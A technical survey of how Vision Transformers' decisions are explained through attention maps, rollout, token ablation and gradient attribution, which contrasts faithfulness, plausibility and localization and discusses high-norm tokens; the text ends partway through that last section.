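# Spatial explanations of Vision Transformers: attention maps, token ablation and feature attribution, and what they miss

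## How a Vision Transformer reads an image and what a heat map says about it

A Vision Transformer (ViT) is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a vector, and mixing information among the vectors over a stack of layers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) took the design almost unchanged from the Transformer, a network first built for machine translation. Given enough training images, the ViT matched or beat the convolutional networks that then dominated image recognition.

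The Base version of the model has 86 million learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it classified an image as it did by reading them directly. People usually rely instead on a heat map, an explanation that gives each patch or pixel a number and displays the numbers as colours over the image. Several quite different calculations produce heat maps, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the model turns pixels into an output.

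### From pixels to a class score

The model ViT-B/16 (B stands for Base and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels) divides a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix to produce a token, the vector that represents the patch from then on. The token also has 768 entries, but this is a coincidence, since in the Large version it has 1,024.

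The token does not yet contain any information about where its patch came from, so the model adds a position code, a learned vector specific to each slot in the grid. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues left the codes out, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 61.4% on a quick test with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They consider this a large gap, but the model still classified most images correctly with no information about how the patches were arranged.

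The model adds a class token, written [CLS], to the 196 patch tokens. This token starts as the same learned vector for every image, and the model uses its final value to classify the image. The first layer therefore receives 197 tokens of 768 numbers each.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and it is the only place in the whole model where that happens. It multiplies every token by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another together set how much of the other token's value flows across. With all the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

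softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a query, here 64. The product QKᵀ is a table of 197 by 197 numbers, each large when a query and a key point in similar directions. The softmax takes the exponential of every entry and divides by the sum of its row, so that each row becomes a set of positive shares adding up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights. Multiplying them by V gives each token a weighted average of the values of all the tokens, its own included.

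The division by √d comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and a softmax over large numbers puts nearly all the weight on one token, which makes training harder.

ViT-B/16 runs this calculation in 12 parallel heads, each with its own matrices, then joins the outputs and mixes them with one more matrix. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the heads of a ViT spread their weight. Even in the lowest layers, some heads covered most of the image, while others stayed close to the patch being processed. In the upper half of the network, most heads spread their weight widely.

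The layer then adds the output of the heads to the token that came in, instead of replacing it. This addition is the skip connection. The second part of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that expands each token to 3,072 numbers and shrinks it back to 768, one token at a time. It has a skip connection too. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, which precedes each part, one layer is

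- z′ = z + attention(z)
- z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

and ViT-B/16 has 12 of them.

This arithmetic makes it hard to match attention weights to places in the image. After the first layer, the token in the top-left position contains information from other patches, so a large attention weight on that token in layer 10 is no longer a weight on the top-left corner of the image. The weight also sets only the share of the token's value vector that is passed on, and that vector may be short or point in a direction unrelated to the class under study.

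After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the 768 numbers of the class token into one score per class, also called a logit, and a softmax converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities. It is usually better to explain the score, because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose that "cow" scores 5 and "ox" scores 4, and the other classes have negligible probabilities, so that the probability of "cow" is 0.73. If hiding a patch lowers "cow" to 4.5 and "ox" to 2, the score for "cow" falls but its probability rises to 0.92. Practice varies, though, and *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) explains the probability.

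The classifier takes only the class token as input, so the 196 patch tokens that leave the last layer have no effect on the score. Methods that need a gradient at those patch tokens therefore get zero. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 explanation methods, had to apply them at the input to the last layer instead.

### Models without a class token

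Many later models dropped the class token. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model for high-resolution work that starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches. The windows shift by about half their width from one layer to the next, so information can cross the old borders. The model merges groups of 2 by 2 tokens between stages, which shrinks the grid for a 224-pixel image from 56 by 56 tokens to 7 by 7. The classifier uses the average of the final 49 tokens. Liu and colleagues found averaging as accurate as a class token, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found much the same for the plain ViT once they changed the learning rate.

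Linear attention departs further from the formula above. *EfficientViT* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2022) computes the similarity of a query and a key as ReLU(Q)ReLU(K)ᵀ, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Without the exponential, the model can multiply keys by values first, which gives a small d by d matrix, and then multiply the queries by that matrix. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square, and the model never computes the full token-by-token table of weights. An analyst can still work the table out separately, as Cai and colleagues did. They found the weights more spread out than in softmax attention.

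These changes are mostly a convenience as far as accuracy is concerned, but some explanation methods depend on the parts that the changes remove. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, then takes the class token's row of the result. Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of their seven transformers, ViT-B/16. Findings about explaining Vision Transformers through attention are therefore often about the original design.

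### Three questions that end in the same picture

A simple attention map shows where attention goes in the last layer. It takes the class token's row of attention weights, averages it over the 12 heads and lays out the 196 patch weights on the 14 by 14 grid. This takes a single run of the model. The map doesn't use a class score, so it is the same whether one wants to explain "cow" or "dog".

In token ablation, we remove a patch, run the model again and record the change in the class score. Testing each patch in turn takes 196 more runs. The result also depends on how the patch is removed, because the removal method can itself disturb the output, a problem called missingness bias.

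Feature attribution methods assign each patch or pixel a share of the class score. They often use the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes slightly. Some methods guarantee that these shares add up to the difference between the image's score and that of a baseline, such as a black image.

Ablation, attribution and attention can give different results for the same image. Suppose two patches each contain one ear of a cow, and the model adds 4 points to the "cow" score if it detects at least one ear. Removing either patch alone changes nothing, so ablation gives both zero. An attribution method that splits the 4 points equally between interchangeable patches gives each one 2. The largest attention weight may be on a patch of sky whose value vector adds nothing to the "cow" score. All three results are correct, but they measure different things, so it would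 be a mistake to use one in place of another or to conclude from the ablation zeros that the ears don't matter.

The ear example also violates an assumption behind heat maps in general. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a heat map as a claim that some parts of the input are more relevant to the decision than others. It notes that work treating such maps as accurate assumes that the parts contribute independently of one another, though the paper does not endorse that assumption. The assumption fails here because either ear can stand in for the other, and one number per patch cannot express that either is enough.

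Measurements on real models show the same kind of disagreement. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared maps from MedGemma, a medical model that takes in both images and text, with maps made by covering patches of chest X-rays and recording the effect. The rank correlation between attention and measured effect was slightly negative for all three versions of the model, between −0.05 and −0.17, and about +0.06 on a second dataset. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, did no better. These models barely responded to random masking, which left little effect for any map to match, so the size of the gap may not carry over to an ordinary image classifier. The results are still good evidence that agreement between the three kinds of map needs checking each time. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) tried attention maps as a less compute-intensive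 substitute for maps made by discarding tokens, but advises against the substitution, arguing that attention maps are best kept as qualitative pictures.

The display hides some of these differences. For example, Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every number and rescale each map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. This is reasonable for a benchmark that has to compare methods with different units, but it makes evidence against a class look as bright as evidence for it. It also gives every map a spot at full brightness, even when no single patch in the image mattered much.

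### Faithful, plausible, well placed

People praise heat maps for three properties that are easy to confuse. *Faithfulness* is how well an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation. *Localization* is how well the map's highlighted areas fall on the object a person has marked with a box or outline.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows how an image tagger labeled two photographs. It gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for cows on a pasture, but its top labels for a cow on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the likely reason, which is that detecting grass is a successful way to classify cows if most cows in the training photographs stand on grass.

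In an extreme case, a classifier might recognise a cow by the grass alone. A faithful heat map would then be bright over the pasture and dark over the animal. It would score poorly on localization, because the annotator drew the box around the cow, and most viewers would think the map was broken. A map that traced the cow would score well and look convincing, but it would mislead anyone deciding whether to use the classifier on a beach. Jacovi and Goldberg give a graver example, in which a judge sees a prediction of reoffending along with its explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

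*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) points out that localization scores measure faithfulness only if the model uses the object and nothing else. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues add that annotations record where a target is, not which evidence a model relied on. Localization scores do not measure plausibility either. The pointing game, a common test, counts a hit whenever the map's brightest pixel lands inside the object's box, so a map of random speckle can pass even though it would not convince a person looking at it. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, the boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so a random peak scores a hit 59% of the time.

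Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) measured this separation in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish three types of brain tumour, with and without an extra objective that rewards heat maps for staying consistent when the scan is flipped or cropped. With the objective, hits in the pointing game rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map's brightness that fell inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Of three faithfulness tests, one improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. The changes are about as large as the spread between test groups, so faithfulness did not clearly change. The study covers only one network and one dataset, but the dataset is apt because earlier work had predicted the tumour type in these scans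 from regions outside the tumour.

Looking at a map cannot show whether it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Dosovitskiy and colleagues conclude from rollout maps that the model attends to regions relevant to the class, but the maps are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something and would fail a strict yes-or-no test.

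Even a perfectly faithful map of the pasture would not show whether the classifier used the broad green area or the fine texture of the blades. These differ in spatial frequency, which is how often brightness or colour varies across the image. Fourier and wavelet transforms can separate them.

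## Attention maps and whether attention weights measure importance

Attention weights are the easiest source for a heat map because the model already computes them on every run. They are never negative and each row adds up to 1, so they look like a list of how much each patch mattered. ViT-B/16 produces 144 tables of these weights for a single image, one for each head in each layer, and there are several ways to combine them into one heat map.

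### From attention tables to a map

The last-layer map averages the class token's attention weights in layer 12 over the heads, and a per-head map shows each of the 12 heads separately. Both maps show attention to tokens that 11 earlier layers have already mixed, so neither shows how information got from the patches to those tokens.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods for tracing attention weights back to the input. The first, attention rollout, treats each attention weight as the share of one token's information that came from another token. An input token's share along one route through the layers is the product of the weights on that route, and its total share is the sum over all routes. Multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers computes this sum.

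The skip connection has to appear in the calculation too, because a token also carries its own earlier contents forward. Abnar and Zuidema add the identity matrix I, which passes every token on unchanged, to the attention matrix A. They then halve the result so that each row still adds up to 1:

Â = (A + I) / 2

For a model with L layers, rollout is the product Â_L ⋯ Â₂ Â₁, and the map is the class token's row of that product.

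A model with two layers, a class token (CLS) and two patches (p1 and p2) is small enough to work through by hand. Each triple below lists one token's attention weights on CLS, p1 and p2.

| Token | Layer 1, A | Layer 1, (A + I)/2 | Layer 2, A | Layer 2, (A + I)/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLS | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
| p1 | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
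| p2 | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.1, 0.9) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

In layer 2, the class token takes 0.6 from itself and 0.4 from p1. Replacing each of these with its own layer 1 row gives

0.6 × (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) + 0.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.4) = (0.36, 0.42, 0.22)

The last-layer map gives p2 zero weight. Rollout gives it 0.22, and most of that (0.16) comes through p1, whose token took in a lot from p2 in layer 1. If we drop the class token's own 0.36 and rescale, p1 gets 66% of the map and p2 gets 34%.

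The second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A standard algorithm finds the largest amount that can flow between the final class token and an input token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. For p2, 0.1 can pass through the class token's layer 1 state and 0.4 through p1's, for a total of 0.5. For p1, the total is 0.7. These totals need not add up to 1, because the algorithm treats each input token separately. The two patches' totals are also closer together than their scores under rollout, which fits Abnar and Zuidema's observation that flow spreads its weight over a set of tokens while rollout is more focused.

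Flow takes much more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with the square of the number of tokens for rollout and with the fourth power for flow. The difference matters little for a sentence of 20 words but a great deal for an image of 196 patches. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason, and rollout became the more common version in vision.

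Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on text. They trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes averaged 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement did not carry over to a larger model that judges the sentiment of sentences. There they compared the maps with gradients, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They advise caution in interpreting the results because the methods make many simplifying assumptions.

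### What made the maps popular

Rollout needs only one run of the model and no gradients. In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) timed it at 0.011 seconds per image on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.09 and 0.18 seconds for two methods that pass relevance backwards through the network. Rollout also uses quantities that the model itself computes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives this as the main argument for rollout, reasoning that attention matrices govern how information gets from the patches to the class token, so a map built from them is closer to the model's own routing than a gradient is.

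*An Interpretable Vision Transformer Framework for Automated Brain Tumor Classification* (2026) shows a typical current use of attention maps. It averages the heads, adds the identity matrix, rescales the rows, multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, and overlays the class token's 14 by 14 row on an MRI scan in translucent colours. Attention weights are also used outside visualization. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) treats them as estimates of each token's relevance to a task.

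The images that most improved the reputation of attention maps probably came from DINO, a training method that uses no labels. In DINO, a student network is given one crop of an image and learns to match a teacher network's output for a different crop. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) showed that the class token's last-layer attention in such a model traced the outlines of objects. Different heads attended to different objects or parts, including small ones such as a flag and partly hidden ones such as bushes.

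They also measured the effect by keeping the brightest part of each map, up to 60% of the total weight, and comparing the resulting mask with outlines drawn by people. The score is the area that the mask and the object share, divided by the total area they cover together.

| Source of the mask | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random control | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| Model trained with labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
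| Model trained with DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

These scores measure localization and provide little evidence about faithfulness. DINO's class token is trained without labels, so there is no classification for its map to explain. The maps of the models trained to classify from labels, in the middle row, score only slightly better than the random control. The outlines are therefore good evidence that DINO's tokens contain information about scene layout, but a poor reason to trust an ordinary classifier's attention map.

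*Teaching Matters* (2022) found a similar pattern when it repeated the test on models trained by several methods. Three other label-free methods (MoCo, MAE and BEiT) could match DINO. Late-layer maps were much worse for models trained with labels and for CLIP, which learns from images with captions, although the gap was smaller in early and middle layers. *ViTAMINS* (2026) still uses last-layer maps to show that a new label-free method separates objects from the background. It says it is unclear whether only DINO's student-and-teacher training produces this effect, but the 2022 results suggest that other methods can too.

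### "High weight, therefore important"

People who use an attention map as an explanation usually rely on an argument like this. The class token puts a large weight on the token at some position in the image, and the class score depends only on the class token, so the patch at that position was important for the score.

For this to work, several other things have to be true:

- The token still stands for the patch it started from.
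- The value vectors are about equally large.
- Skip connections and MLPs make no difference.
- Averaging the heads loses nothing that matters.
- One map serves every class.

Rollout is meant to avoid relying on the claim about tokens and patches, and it partly accounts for skip connections. It still depends on the other claims as much as a last-layer map does.

### Tokens drift away from their patches

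*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether a simple linear classifier could recover a token's place in the grid from its vector. In early layers it almost always could. In the deepest layers its accuracy fell to about 20%, for a ViT trained with labels and for DINOv2, a successor to DINO. This shows that a late token no longer clearly identifies one place in the image, though it may still hold the contents of its own patch.

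*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that information moves between tokens. Shi and colleagues scored every patch by how closely its final token resembled the class token, the model's summary of the image. The highest-scoring patches were mostly background. They then masked patches in the original image and ran the model again. Masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the highest-scoring, did not hurt accuracy, while masking the lowest-scoring 70% made it collapse. They conclude that information about the object had spread into background tokens.

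Shi and colleagues' score measures similarity, so their experiment does not test attention maps directly, but it does undermine the inference from a token to its patch. They also trained small ViTs with attention confined to local windows, which limits how far information can travel. With windows in every layer, the top-scoring patch fell inside the object's box in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%. Accuracy dropped from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the long-range mixing that degrades the map seems to help the model.

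A bright background spot in a last-layer map is therefore ambiguous. The model may be using the background, like the classifier that recognises cows by their pasture, or it may be storing information about the cow in a token that came from a patch of grass. Tests that intervene on tokens are ambiguous in the same way. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupted tokens in the image-reading part of several vision-language models, and the tokens that strongly affected the output did not consistently lie on the object that the question was about. High-norm tokens are an extreme case, because they attract attention although their patches are often plain background.

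Rollout addresses this by tracing each token's contents back to their source, and in the small example it correctly shows that much of p1's content came from p2. But it uses only the attention weights. If 80% of the new material in p1's token came from p2 but had no effect on the model's output, rollout would still rate p2 as important.

### Large weights on empty vectors

An attention weight sets the share of a value vector that gets through, so a large share of nothing is still nothing. Suppose that the last attention step has a single head, and the class token puts 0.7 on a patch of sky and 0.3 on a cow's ear. The sky's value vector is zero, and the ear's is worth 6 points of the "cow" score. The step adds

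0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points

and all of it comes from the ear, though the map is more than twice as bright over the sky. This one case is enough to show that a high weight does not imply a large contribution.

The sky token does affect the score, however. If we drop it from the computation, the softmax reassigns its 0.7 to the ear, the ear's weight rises to 1 and the step adds 6 points. The sky was lowering the score by taking attention away from the ear, which a reader couldn't infer from a map that shows the sky as the main reason for "cow".

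Real value vectors are rarely exactly zero, but their lengths do vary. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, added direction, because vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out. Their measure for each token is

contribution = attention weight × (length of value vector / length of output) × cos θ

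where the value vector has already passed through the head's output matrix, and θ is its angle to the output of the attention step. The contributions add up to 1 and can be negative. If values of −1, 4 and 0 along a single axis get weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the output is −0.5 + 1.6 + 0 = 1.1. The contributions are then about −0.45, 1.45 and 0. The token with the largest weight pulls against the result.

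Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four language models. They ranked tokens in several ways, set the top-ranked value vectors to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention gave the least reliable ranking, multiplying by length improved it, and including direction gave the best one. The test somewhat favours their measure, which is built from the same value vectors that the test removes. They also left "sink" tokens out of the main comparison. These tokens, often the first in a text, receive a lot of attention and contribute very little. Cunningham and Cirone argue that sinks actively damp the output, much as the sky does in the example.

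*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) argues that attention weights gate how much signal a region can inject, so removing a region with a lot of attention should tend to have a larger effect. This tendency is plausible, and it would explain why attention maps sometimes agree with ablation. But even a weight of 0.7 doesn't guarantee that any particular amount of signal arrives. A weight of zero does guarantee that nothing passes directly between two tokens in that head, though signal can still travel indirectly, as with p2 in the rollout example.

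### Skip connections, MLPs and heads

Abnar and Zuidema included skip connections in rollout from the start, so the criticism in *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) that rollout ignores them isn't quite right. The problem is that rollout gives the skip connection a fixed weight of one half. *Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) criticizes earlier methods for assuming that the skip connection and the attention weights have equal influence, regardless of the tokens.

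The weight given to the skip connection can change which patch ranks highest. In the small example, rollout with equal weight on the identity and attention matrices gives p1 0.42 and p2 0.22. If we leave out the identity matrix and multiply the raw attention matrices, p1 gets 0.28 and p2 gets 0.68. The two patches tie when the skip connection has a quarter of the weight. In a real layer, the right split depends on how long the incoming token vector is compared with the vector attention adds to it, which can differ from token to token.

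The MLP can't move information between positions, but it can lengthen or shrink a token's vector or turn it in a direction that later layers ignore, and attention weights don't reflect these changes. To account for them, *LIG* (2026) divides the contributions within each layer into a part from attention and a part from the MLP. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, point out that rollout also leaves out the final classifier. At best, rollout shows which patches the encoder drew on, not how the classifier used them.

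Multiplying attention across many layers can also make a map nearly uniform. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) computed rollout on bird photographs for MAE, a model trained to fill in hidden patches. The variance of the weights across the 196 patches was about 0.0000011. The average weight is 1/196, or 0.0051, so a typical patch differed from the average by about a fifth. The usual rescaling from 0 to 1 would hide how small these differences are.

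Averaging attention weights across heads can hide which tokens matter, because the softmax makes every head's weights add up to 1 regardless of how much the head contributes. Suppose one head puts 0.9 on p1 and 0.1 on p2, and a second head does the reverse. The average is 0.5 for each. But if the matrix that combines the heads shrinks the second head's output almost to nothing, p1 matters far more than p2.

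Abnar and Zuidema say that they averaged the heads for simplicity. Their appendix has a version for a single head, which multiplies that head's attention matrix by the averaged rollout of all the layers below. They keep the average in the lower layers because the network mixes the heads' outputs after each attention step, so a head can't be traced separately through those layers.

### One map for every class

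Rollout, like a last-layer map, ignores the class score. Wu and colleagues scored explanation methods twice, once for the class the model predicted and once for the true class. Most methods got slightly different results, but raw attention and rollout each got the same results both times, to the second decimal on all three datasets, because each produced the same map for both classes.

An attention map may be adequate for showing which parts of an image the encoder gathered information from, but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "cow" instead of "dog". The usual remedy is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class, which brings the method closer to feature attribution.

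These objections limit what attention maps can show. A high weight shows that one token could draw information from another. We need separate evidence to establish how much information moved, whether it came from the image patch at the source token's position, and whether it raised the class score.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Much of this argument took place in language research before ViTs existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention weights should change the prediction.

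Neither held up consistently. On the text classification tasks, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. Very different attention weights could also leave the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the model's attention highlighted the word "waste". An alternative set of weights highlighted "was", and the model still gave the review a score of 0.01.

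Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the experiment with alternative weights. They argued that a model learns its attention together with its other parameters, whereas Jain and Wallace had inserted the alternative weights after training, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that attention can be one explanation among several.

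One of their checks replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On a task of sorting news articles, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could not have explained much on that task. Another check gives a model's learned weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On a task of identifying diabetes patients from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model trained specifically to attend elsewhere. Learned attention therefore carries usable information about which words matter, at least on some tasks.

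The two sides were partly answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that attention weights aren't arbitrary, which is compatible with Jain and Wallace's finding that the weights often rank words differently from gradients and deletion. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side has definitive theoretical support. *On explaining with attention matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) argues that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and that "efficient attention", which isolates the effective part of the attention matrix, has a causal role in predictions.

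A 2019 result from Jain and Wallace seems especially relevant to ViTs. When they repeated their tests with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the same classification tasks. Attention was a fairly good guide to importance when each vector represented only its own word. A ViT mixes information between tokens in every layer, so it is more like the original encoder, which had lower correlations.

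### Repair by measuring the tokens

Wu and colleagues designed TokenTM for ViTs to deal with the neglect of value vectors and MLPs. It starts from the observation that both parts of a layer output a sum of original tokens (from the skip connection) and transformed tokens. For each token, it computes two quantities:

- the length of the transformed token divided by the length of the original
- the cosine of the angle between the two, put through a softmax over all tokens so that it is always positive

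The product of the two is the token's transformation weight. In the attention part, TokenTM multiplies each attention weight by the transformation weight of the token it points to and by the positive part of the gradient for the chosen class. It then averages over the heads and adds the identity matrix. It builds the same kind of matrix for the MLP, but with no exchange between tokens. Finally, TokenTM weights the input tokens by their lengths and multiplies the matrices of all layers, as rollout does.

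TokenTM handles the sky counterexample because the transformed token has zero length, so the sky gets no credit. Its use of direction is harder to justify. TokenTM compares the direction of a transformed token with that of its earlier state, which shows how much the token has changed, but a token might have to change a lot to become useful evidence for "cow".

Wu and colleagues added the components one at a time, using ViT-B on ImageNet. Overlap is the average agreement between the map and the object's outline. The deletion score summarises the model's accuracy as pixels are removed from most to least important, so lower is better.

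| Version | Overlap with object | Deletion score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient-weighted attention without aggregation | 33.42 | 31.95 |
| Adding aggregation across layers | 58.34 | 16.98 |
| Adding token length | 59.59 | 16.28 |
| Adding token direction | 60.29 | 16.18 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from aggregating across layers. Length and direction together add 2 points of overlap and lower the deletion score by 0.8, which is surprisingly little given how serious the objection about value vectors is in principle. The gradient may already correct for most of the problem. The gradient of the score with respect to an attention weight is the dot product of the value vector with the direction that raises the score, so it is zero when the value vector is zero. Token length would probably matter more in a method without gradients, such as plain rollout, but the table doesn't include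 that comparison.

### Repair by filtering the weights

Ayyar and colleagues, by contrast, argue that attention is a valuable signal that needs cleaning. Their method, RFEM, uses only the attention weights. It runs rollout separately for each head, then sets each entry in the resulting table to 1 if it is more than K standard deviations above the table's mean and to 0 otherwise. The final map is a sum over the heads, each weighted in proportion to its largest entry before filtering. A second version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by class gradients.

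The aim is to keep rare, strong values and remove the diffuse background that averaging produces. Ayyar and colleagues compared the maps with records of where people looked in photographs of Mexican buildings. For a second set of images, SALICON, they used mouse-pointing data as a substitute for gaze.

| Test | Rollout | RFEM | RFEM-Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with gaze, buildings | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.489 |
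| Correlation with pointing, SALICON | 0.550 | 0.603 | 0.676 |
| Deletion score, buildings (lower is better) | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.282 |
| Deletion score, SALICON (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.323 | 0.321 |

Filtering makes the maps look more like human attention and so more plausible, but the evidence that it makes them more faithful is weaker. On the building photographs, plain filtering improves the deletion score by 0.022, while the spread between images is about 0.17. On SALICON it has almost no effect. Class gradients help more on the building photographs. RFEM is at least fast, taking 0.012 seconds per image.

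RFEM multiplies same-numbered heads together across layers, even though head 1 in layer 5 has no special connection with head 1 in layer 6. The numbering is arbitrary, and the network mixes the heads between layers. Abnar and Zuidema avoided this construction for that reason. RFEM's filter also relies on rare, strong attention being informative. High-norm tokens receive this kind of attention, so a threshold could keep their false bright spots and delete weaker but genuine evidence.

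### Position or content

Both repairs are meant to make attention a better measure of importance. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* instead examines why two tokens match. An attention map doesn't show whether a query and a key point in similar directions because of what their patches contain, where the patches are in the grid, or some combination of the two.

The method first splits every token into three parts. Averaging all tokens over many images and all places gives a vector common to the whole layer. Averaging the tokens at one place over many images, and subtracting the common vector, gives the position part for that place. Whatever remains in a particular image is the content part:

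token = common part + position part + content part

Before the softmax, a head computes a score as the product of two tokens with a matrix between them. Replacing each token with its three parts splits the score into terms such as content with content, content with position, and position with position. The method then applies a singular value decomposition to the matrix, which breaks it into independent pairs of directions. Each pair has one direction for queries, one for keys, and a strength. The analyst can then measure how much of each pair's interaction comes from position and how much from content.

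The paper applied this to 5,000 ImageNet images, using a ViT-B/16 trained with labels and a DINOv2 model of the same size. In both models, interactions involving content accounted for most of the energy (the squared size of the terms). DINOv2 had a larger share of content-with-position interactions, which depend on both what a patch shows and where it is. Some heads matched mainly on content and others mainly on position, which is another reason to be wary of averaging heads.

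The models also differed in their position parts, which kept the shape of a two-dimensional grid through all 12 layers of DINOv2 but had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5 of the ViT trained with labels. This difference may help explain why models trained without labels have tidier attention maps, although the paper offers it as an explanation of how DINOv2 recognises whole shapes.

A weight that depends only on position would put a bright spot in the same place on the heat map for every photograph, so comparing maps across many unrelated images is a sensible check before interpreting a spot. The content part, which the paper calls semantic, is what remains after subtracting two averages, so it can include colour, texture and lighting as well as meaning. It also includes whatever the token has absorbed from other patches. The analysis covers only queries and keys, so it can explain why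 a patch of sky received a weight of 0.7, but not whether the sky's value vector then added anything to the score.

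## High-norm tokens and false bright spots in attention maps

In some large Vision Transformers, the attention map has a few very bright spots on plain sky, walls or grass, while the rest is nearly dark. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced these spots to high-norm tokens. A token's norm is the length of its vector. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a norm between 0 and 100 after the last layer, but 2.37% had a norm above 150, and these few received much of the class token's attention.

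The high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training. Only the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes had them. They mostly belonged to patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, and they were more common near the border of the image, where photographs tend to show background. The original DINO and MAE had no such tokens. Darcet and colleagues suggest that MAE has none because its training scores patches separately and never requires a summary of the whole image. But DINO's training does require one, so this can't be the full explanation.

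### What the long vectors contain

Darcet and colleagues took single tokens from the largest DINOv2 model and trained simple linear models to recover different kinds of information from them.

| Information to recover | Ordinary patch token | High-norm token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the grid (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
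| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

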